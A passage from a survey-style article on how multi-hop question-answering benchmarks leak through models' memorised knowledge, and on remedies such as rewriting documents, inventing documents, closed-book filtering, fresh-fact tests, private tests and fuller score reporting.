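Each of these answers should also have a supporting citation. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined 34 multi-hop questions that a system had answered correctly without retrieving all the required evidence. In 26, the system had taken a shortcut through a single passage. In the other 8, the answer appeared nowhere in the retrieved text, so it must have come from memory. Checking that the final answer appears in a cited passage would catch those 8 but miss the 26 shortcuts, while checking a citation for every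 step would catch both.

A model that remembers an answer could still produce a full set of correct steps and citations to justify it. The strongest test is to change the documents and see whether the answer changes with them. *RAG-Stress* (2026) takes questions that a model can answer without documents, edits one statement in a document to support a different answer, and counts how often the model adopts the new answer. A model that adopts it must have used the document. The rate depended on the instructions and on where the edited text appeared, so a model that keeps its original answer in one setup may still use documents in another.

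Removing documents can be informative too. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced a keyword retriever with three newer ones on HotpotQA and examined questions where a new retriever missed a relevant passage that the old one had found. Counting each retriever's cases separately, the reader had answered 79 of these correctly with the old passages but got 76 of those wrong with the new ones. In those 76 cases the answers clearly depended on the retrieved text, even though HotpotQA is one of the easier datasets to answer from memory.

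Neither result shows that a model connected several facts, since it could have copied its answer from one passage. A researcher could test whether it connected them by changing an early fact and leaving the rest alone. If the paragraph on Giles said that he died in Dublin, and other paragraphs placed Dublin in Ireland and gave Ireland's currency, a model that combined these facts would answer "the euro", while one that had memorized the original answer or guessed it from his name would still answer "pound sterling".

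## Ways to make a test depend on its documents again

A researcher could extend the Dublin edit to a whole benchmark by changing a fact behind every question so that the remembered answers become wrong. They could also invent the documents, remove the questions that models can already answer from memory, or ask about events too recent for models to have learned about.

### Changing facts in the documents

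Fang and colleagues tried to repair LongBench's multi-hop questions by having a language model rewrite their documents. Their method first flags the questions that need repair, counting a failure on a reworded question as leakage. The 61% it flagged in MuSiQue therefore probably include many that are just hard. Rewriting the documents for those questions doesn't fix anything and may introduce errors.

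The method then searches for the passages containing the evidence. DeepSeek-R1 answers a reworded version of the question and writes out its reasoning, and the method uses the question, reasoning and answer together as a search query. If DeepSeek-R1 can answer from the retrieved passages alone, the method treats them as the evidence. Otherwise it searches again. This check is least reliable for the questions that leak. If DeepSeek-R1 has memorized where Giles died, it can answer correctly even when the passages don't mention his death, and the method may then rewrite the wrong text.

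Finally, a language model writes several versions of the evidence that contradict the original, for example by changing "Dubai" to "Mars". The method keeps the version with the highest value of

CPPL = PPL(q) − PPL(q | passage)

PPL(q) is the perplexity of the question on its own, and PPL(q | passage) is its perplexity given the rewritten passage. Fang and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that the passage strongly contradicts what the model knows. But PPL(q) is the same for every version of the passage, so the rule just picks the one that makes the question easiest to predict. A passage that repeats the question's wording could score well without contradicting anything.

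The table shows the percentage of MuSiQue questions that each model answered correctly, using the same loose version of exact match as before.

| Model | No documents | Original documents | Rewritten documents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 51 | 39 | −12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 57 | 41 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14 | 36 | 29 | −7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 42 | 37 | −5 |
| Phi-4 | 12 | 23 | 21 | −2 |
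| Qwen3-32B | 12 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10 | 34 | 36 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 23 | 33 | +10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 28 | 33 | +5 |

The models with the highest closed-book scores lost the most, with a rank correlation of about 0.96 between closed-book score and loss. This is decent evidence that the rewriting reduced the help models got from memory, although the four models that lost the most also had the highest original scores and so had more to lose.

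Three models scored higher with the rewritten documents, which being unable to rely on memory can't explain. Perhaps some of the new passages state the answer more directly, letting a model skip a step. Rewriting the documents also cut GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2.5-32B from 17 points to 3. The smaller gap may be a fairer comparison of how well the two models read, or the rewritten test may be worse at telling them apart.

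On HotpotQA, all eleven models tested lost between 6 and 30 points. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler repair there, in which a model picked a random new answer and changed the evidence to match. Across ten models, the average score fell from 60.3 to 45.4 with random answers and to 40.5 with the full method. They conclude that the full method is more resistant to cheating. But the remembered answer is wrong in both versions, so the full method's larger drop could just as well come from its documents being less plausible or less consistent.

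### Trusting a document over memory

A rewritten test also measures whether a model trusts a document over its own memory. Suppose the rewritten paragraph on Giles says he died in Dublin. A model may read it correctly, remember that he died in Belfast, decide that the paragraph is wrong and answer "pound sterling". It gets the same score as a model that ignored the paragraph. A company whose system answers from its latest internal policies would want the model to follow the document, but someone searching the open web, where many pages contain mistakes, might not.

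*Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (2024) found that false statements in the prompt greatly confused models. A model could still produce the right sequence of steps but fill it with the wrong knowledge, which looks like a reasoning failure if only the final answer is scored. Researchers could partly separate these errors from reasoning failures by counting how often wrong answers to rewritten questions match the original answers. A match would suggest that the model's memory had overridden the document.

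SeedRG avoids most of this conflict by inventing the entities in the question as well. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) keeps MuSiQue's questions but replaces the answer to every step with an invented name. In its version of the Giles question, Giles would die in an invented town, in an invented country with an invented currency. The model's memory of Belfast would still conflict with the first step, but the model would have no memories of the invented places to interfere with the later steps.

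Yun and colleagues had a language model rewrite the gold paragraphs to match the new chain. They also added false chains, one for each hop, that branch off at different steps and lead to wrong answers of the same type. These are the exact match scores.

| Paragraphs given to the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Original gold paragraphs | 59.1 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten gold paragraphs | 50.9 | 24.8 |
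| Rewritten gold paragraphs and false chains | 47.7 | 19.3 |

The closed-book scores show that the repair worked as intended. Rewriting also lowered both models' scores more than the false chains did. Gemini lost 8.2 points from rewriting, including any loss from damage to the text or conflict over the first step, so memory had probably added no more than about eight points to its score when it had the gold paragraphs. This limit is rough because rewriting may also have made some questions easier. Another table in the paper lists Gemini's score on the full test as 44.3 instead of 47.7, so small differences on CRiT-QA are not very reliable.

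Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *COFCA*, changed both the documents and the questions. They took 300 Wikipedia passages, had a language model replace names and other key details, and translated the text into Chinese and back. People then checked the grammar and searched the web to make sure the new details did not exist. A language model wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question about each passage, for a total of 900. The paper also calls this set of questions IRE.

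On the new questions, GPT-4's exact match was 53.1 for two hops, 44.5 for three and 42.3 for four. The average, weighted by MuSiQue's mix of hops, is 48.6, compared with 57.3 on a sample of real MuSiQue questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that data contamination explains such gaps. It may explain part of this one, but the new questions may also be harder. CRiT-QA makes a cleaner comparison because it keeps the questions the same. The new questions also test several steps of reasoning within one passage, so they are of little use for testing whether a system can find several documents.

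Preventing models from relying on memory does not remove shortcuts. In a test that also asked for each step, GPT-4 answered 44.3% of the two-hop questions correctly, but 8.0 percentage points of that came from questions where it failed at least one step. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 31.0% and 17.7 points, so it failed at least one step in more than half of the questions it answered correctly. Exact-match scoring probably exaggerates this by marking some correct answers wrong.

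Researchers can use a rewritten test alongside the original. For example, *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) evaluates models on CofCA, a rewritten test, as well as on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. A method that improves scores on the older datasets but not on CofCA is worth investigating further.

### Invented documents released in stages

For *REPLIQA* (2024), Monteiro, Noël and colleagues hired a company whose writers invented 17,954 documents about imaginary people, places and events. Each is about 1,000 words long and has five questions. One document describes a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University. The question writers saw only a summary of each document, so about a fifth of the questions could not be answered from the full text.

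Monteiro and colleagues divided the documents into five sets and released them one at a time.

| Set | Release date |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 June 2024 |
| 1 | 9 December 2024 |
| 2 | 10 February 2025 |
| 3 | 14 April 2025 |
| 4 | 9 June 2025 |

They tested 18 models on set 0. This meant sending its text to outside companies, so they treated the set as potentially leaked even before its release.

Several models also answered the questions without documents. Their recall of the words in the reference answers was low on RepLiQA, but on TriviaQA, removing the documents hardly lowered recall and even raised it slightly for the two GPT models. A TriviaQA score with documents is therefore weak evidence of how well those models read.

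Larger models usually did better than smaller ones on TriviaQA, but on RepLiQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4o and Command R beat the larger Command R+. This may mean that larger models' TriviaQA scores depend more on memory. But the recall metric doesn't penalise long answers, so the smaller models may have done well partly because they wrote more.

The staggered releases could also have helped detect leakage. The researchers assigned documents to sets at random within each topic, so the sets should be about equally hard. If a model whose training ended in March 2025 did better on sets 1 and 2 than on sets 3 and 4, it had probably learned some of the released documents. This comparison no longer works for models trained after June 2025, because they could have seen all five sets.

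By December 2026, the last set had been public for about 18 months. The licence allows developers to train on the documents, although Monteiro and colleagues ask them not to. Current models may therefore have trained on any of the sets, but a closed-book test would show whether a particular model can answer the questions from memory.

The company paid its workers a total of 620 rupees per document, a little over $7 at 2024 exchange rates. For the whole collection, that comes to about 11 million rupees, or roughly $130,000, before the company's fee. RepLiQA tests reading within single documents. A multi-hop equivalent would need invented documents that refer to one another consistently, which would probably cost more.

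### Removing questions that models already know

It is much cheaper to ask models every question closed-book and drop those they get right. Arya (2026), in *RECON*, did this for a test based on 24 long case files about invented crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. Three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tried each of the 1,604 questions without the files. Arya removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of them answered correctly.

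Because the cases are invented, the models can't have learned the facts from the web, so the filter mostly removes questions that are easy to guess. Some questions are multiple-choice, with up to six options. If three models guessed independently among six, at least two would be right about 7% of the time. Some sound questions may therefore have been removed by chance, although the models could abstain instead of guessing.

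When a test uses real documents, this kind of filter becomes less effective over time, as MuSiQue's did. A new filter based on GPT-5 would remove the quarter of MuSiQue that GPT-5 answers closed-book, but later models would know some of the rest. Repeating the filter for each generation of models would leave fewer questions, about increasingly obscure subjects. Scores from different years would then come from different tests.

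The filter also gives an advantage to models unlike the ones it uses, and this alone can make two equally accurate models score differently. Suppose models A and B can each answer 20% of the questions from memory, and half of those questions are the same for both. Given the documents, each model answers all of its 20% and half of the other questions, so both score 60%. If the filter removes every question A can answer from memory, A's score falls to 50%, but B's falls only to 56% because B can still answer an eighth of the remaining questions from memory.

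Arya also tested all three filter models on the remaining questions. The resulting bias is probably small, because the cases are invented and questions were removed only if they were easy for two models. On a Wikipedia-based test, the bias could be large enough to change the ranking.

### New questions about old pages

A new benchmark can leak from the day of its release if its documents are already in models' training data. For *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 917 questions in Chinese, each based on two web pages about different fields. GPT-5.4 answered 47.2% of the bridge questions and 32.3% of the comparison questions closed-book, compared with averages of 33.0% and 26.4% across the eight models tested.

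One model can answer nearly half of the bridge questions without documents. For those questions, it is hard to accept Gan and colleagues' claim that these scores are evidence of questions that go beyond what models already know. By comparison, GPT-5's closed-book exact match on MuSiQue was only 25.0, although the scoring and the models differ. The pages came from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers often use for training, so many of the facts behind the new questions were not themselves new.

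Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) designed the 162 questions in *MERRIN* so that text alone would not be enough to answer them. The questions require several steps of reasoning and evidence from images, video or other non-text sources. To check that text was insufficient, they split each question into parts and tried to answer them with text-only web searches, then searched again using the known answer. A question passed only if at least one part remained unanswered after both searches.

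Six models still scored 17.3% on average without search, so searching the web for shortcuts evidently doesn't catch everything a model can remember, infer or guess. For each benchmark, the table compares the strongest closed-book model's scores under different conditions. "Best search" is its highest score with a search tool, and "Gold evidence" is its score when given the right sources.

| Benchmark | Model | No documents | Best search | Gold evidence |
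|---|---|---|---|---|
| CortexBench, bridge | GPT-5.4 | 47.2 | 60.9 | 96.1 |
| CortexBench, comparison | GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 51.6 | 94.5 |
| MERRIN | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 40.1 | 47.7 |

MERRIN has the lower closed-book score, but it isn't necessarily the better test of search. Perfect search would raise Gemini's score on MERRIN by only about 8 points, because the model fails many questions even with the right evidence. On CortexBench's bridge questions, perfect search could raise GPT-5.4's score by about 35 points. A closed-book score measures how well a model does without the documents, but estimating how much improved retrieval could help also requires the model's score with gold evidence.

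### Fresh facts and private tests

Questions about very recent facts, like those in LiveBrowseComp, keep closed-book scores low until developers release models trained on pages that report those facts, which may take less than a year. Fang and colleagues point out that keeping such tests up to date takes a lot of human work, and that new pages can repeat old facts.

Replacing the questions also makes progress harder to measure. A system that scores 40% on one 335-question edition could easily score up to seven points higher or lower on the next by chance, even if it is equally good at both. Paired comparisons, which make small differences visible, aren't possible between editions because the questions change. One edition may also be harder than another. Researchers can estimate how much harder by testing a few older models on every edition, ideally models with public weights, because companies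 cannot withdraw them.

A private test set lasts longer, but only if people keep the questions away from model developers. Sending the questions to a commercial model exposes them to its developer, which is why Monteiro and colleagues treated their first set as leaked. The documents also have to be private, so that models can't learn the source texts in training.

Many organisations have such documents. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026) describes a way to turn them into a multi-hop test. The program picks a document, retrieves similar ones and prompts a language model to find a topic that connects them. The model then writes a question and answer. A second model checks the answer. If any single document is enough to answer the question, the second model rejects it and gives feedback for another attempt. The program can also make questions unanswerable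 by withholding the relevant documents, much as MuSiQue-Full does.

Brehme and Jatowt tested the method on documents from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. For each dataset, about 480 of 600 generated questions passed the checks. In samples of 100, people judged that 91% of the HotpotQA questions and 85% of the MuSiQue questions required several documents. RAG systems generally scored higher on the generated questions than on the originals, but changing the retriever or reader had similar effects on both sets.

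These results suggest that the method produces usable questions, but there may still be leakage because the documents came from Wikipedia. Questions built from private documents should have much less leakage if the models haven't trained on those documents and the subject isn't common knowledge. However, outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the test, and scores from different organisations aren't comparable. A private test can help a company choose a system, but researchers still need public tests.

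### Better reporting on existing tests

Researchers can learn much more from MuSiQue without changing it if they report a closed-book score for every model, using the same questions, scoring and instructions about guessing. This score can change how models compare. In Gan and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro look about equally good on bridge questions when they can search repeatedly, scoring 60.9% and 63.0%. But GPT-5.4 scored 47.2% closed-book, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.9%.

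If both models kept all their correct closed-book answers when they searched, GPT-5.4 correctly answered about 26% of the questions it had missed closed-book, and Gemini 3 Pro about 46%. Gemini would then be much better at finding and using new information, even though the published scores differ by only two points. GPT-5.4 may have lost some of its correct answers while searching, but it would need to have lost almost a quarter of them to match Gemini on the questions it had missed.

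Researchers could test the reader model closed-book, without the documents, and report its accuracy separately for the questions it did and did not answer correctly that way. They should ask each question several times, because one correct answer may be luck and one failure doesn't prove that the model can't answer it. This works best for comparing retrieval methods with the same reader model. Different reader models fail different questions closed-book, so comparisons between them still need the overall scores.

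Benchmark results should also include the share of gold documents retrieved, alongside answer accuracy. Arya also split accuracy by whether the system had retrieved all the evidence. RAG systems answered 20.6% of questions correctly when they had all of it and 1.3% when some was missing. Retrieving the evidence was far from enough, since the systems still failed about four in five questions when they had it. The 1.3% figure is good evidence that RECON's questions depend on their documents, because accuracy with missing evidence would stay much higher on a benchmark with heavy leakage.

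A score with gold evidence shows how many questions the reader model can answer when retrieval is perfect. All of these measures cost little compared with building a dataset, especially closed-book tests, which use short prompts. They miss some effects of memory, such as its influence on search queries.

None of the repairs stops developers from training on similar questions, which can improve performance on both new and old tests. The table shows how each repair addresses the other causes of leakage.

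| Repair | Leaked questions | Learned source texts | Guessing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change facts in existing documents | Fixed until the new version leaks | Fixed for the changed facts | Reduced, especially if answers are invented | Also tests trust in documents; may damage questions |
| Invent new documents | Fixed until models train on them | Fixed until models train on them | Reduced | Paying writers |
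| Remove questions that models know | Reduced for models like those in the filter | Reduced for models like those in the filter | Reduced | Ages quickly; favours other models |
| Ask about fresh facts | Fixed for a limited time | Fixed for a limited time | Reduced | Constant replacement; editions are hard to compare |
| Keep only the questions private | Fixed while they stay private | Not fixed | Not fixed | Outsiders cannot check results |
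| Keep questions and documents private | Fixed while they stay private | Mostly fixed | Not fixed | Results are not comparable between organisations |
| Report closed-book, retrieval and gold-evidence scores | Measured, not fixed | Measured, not fixed | Measured, not fixed | Extra test runs |
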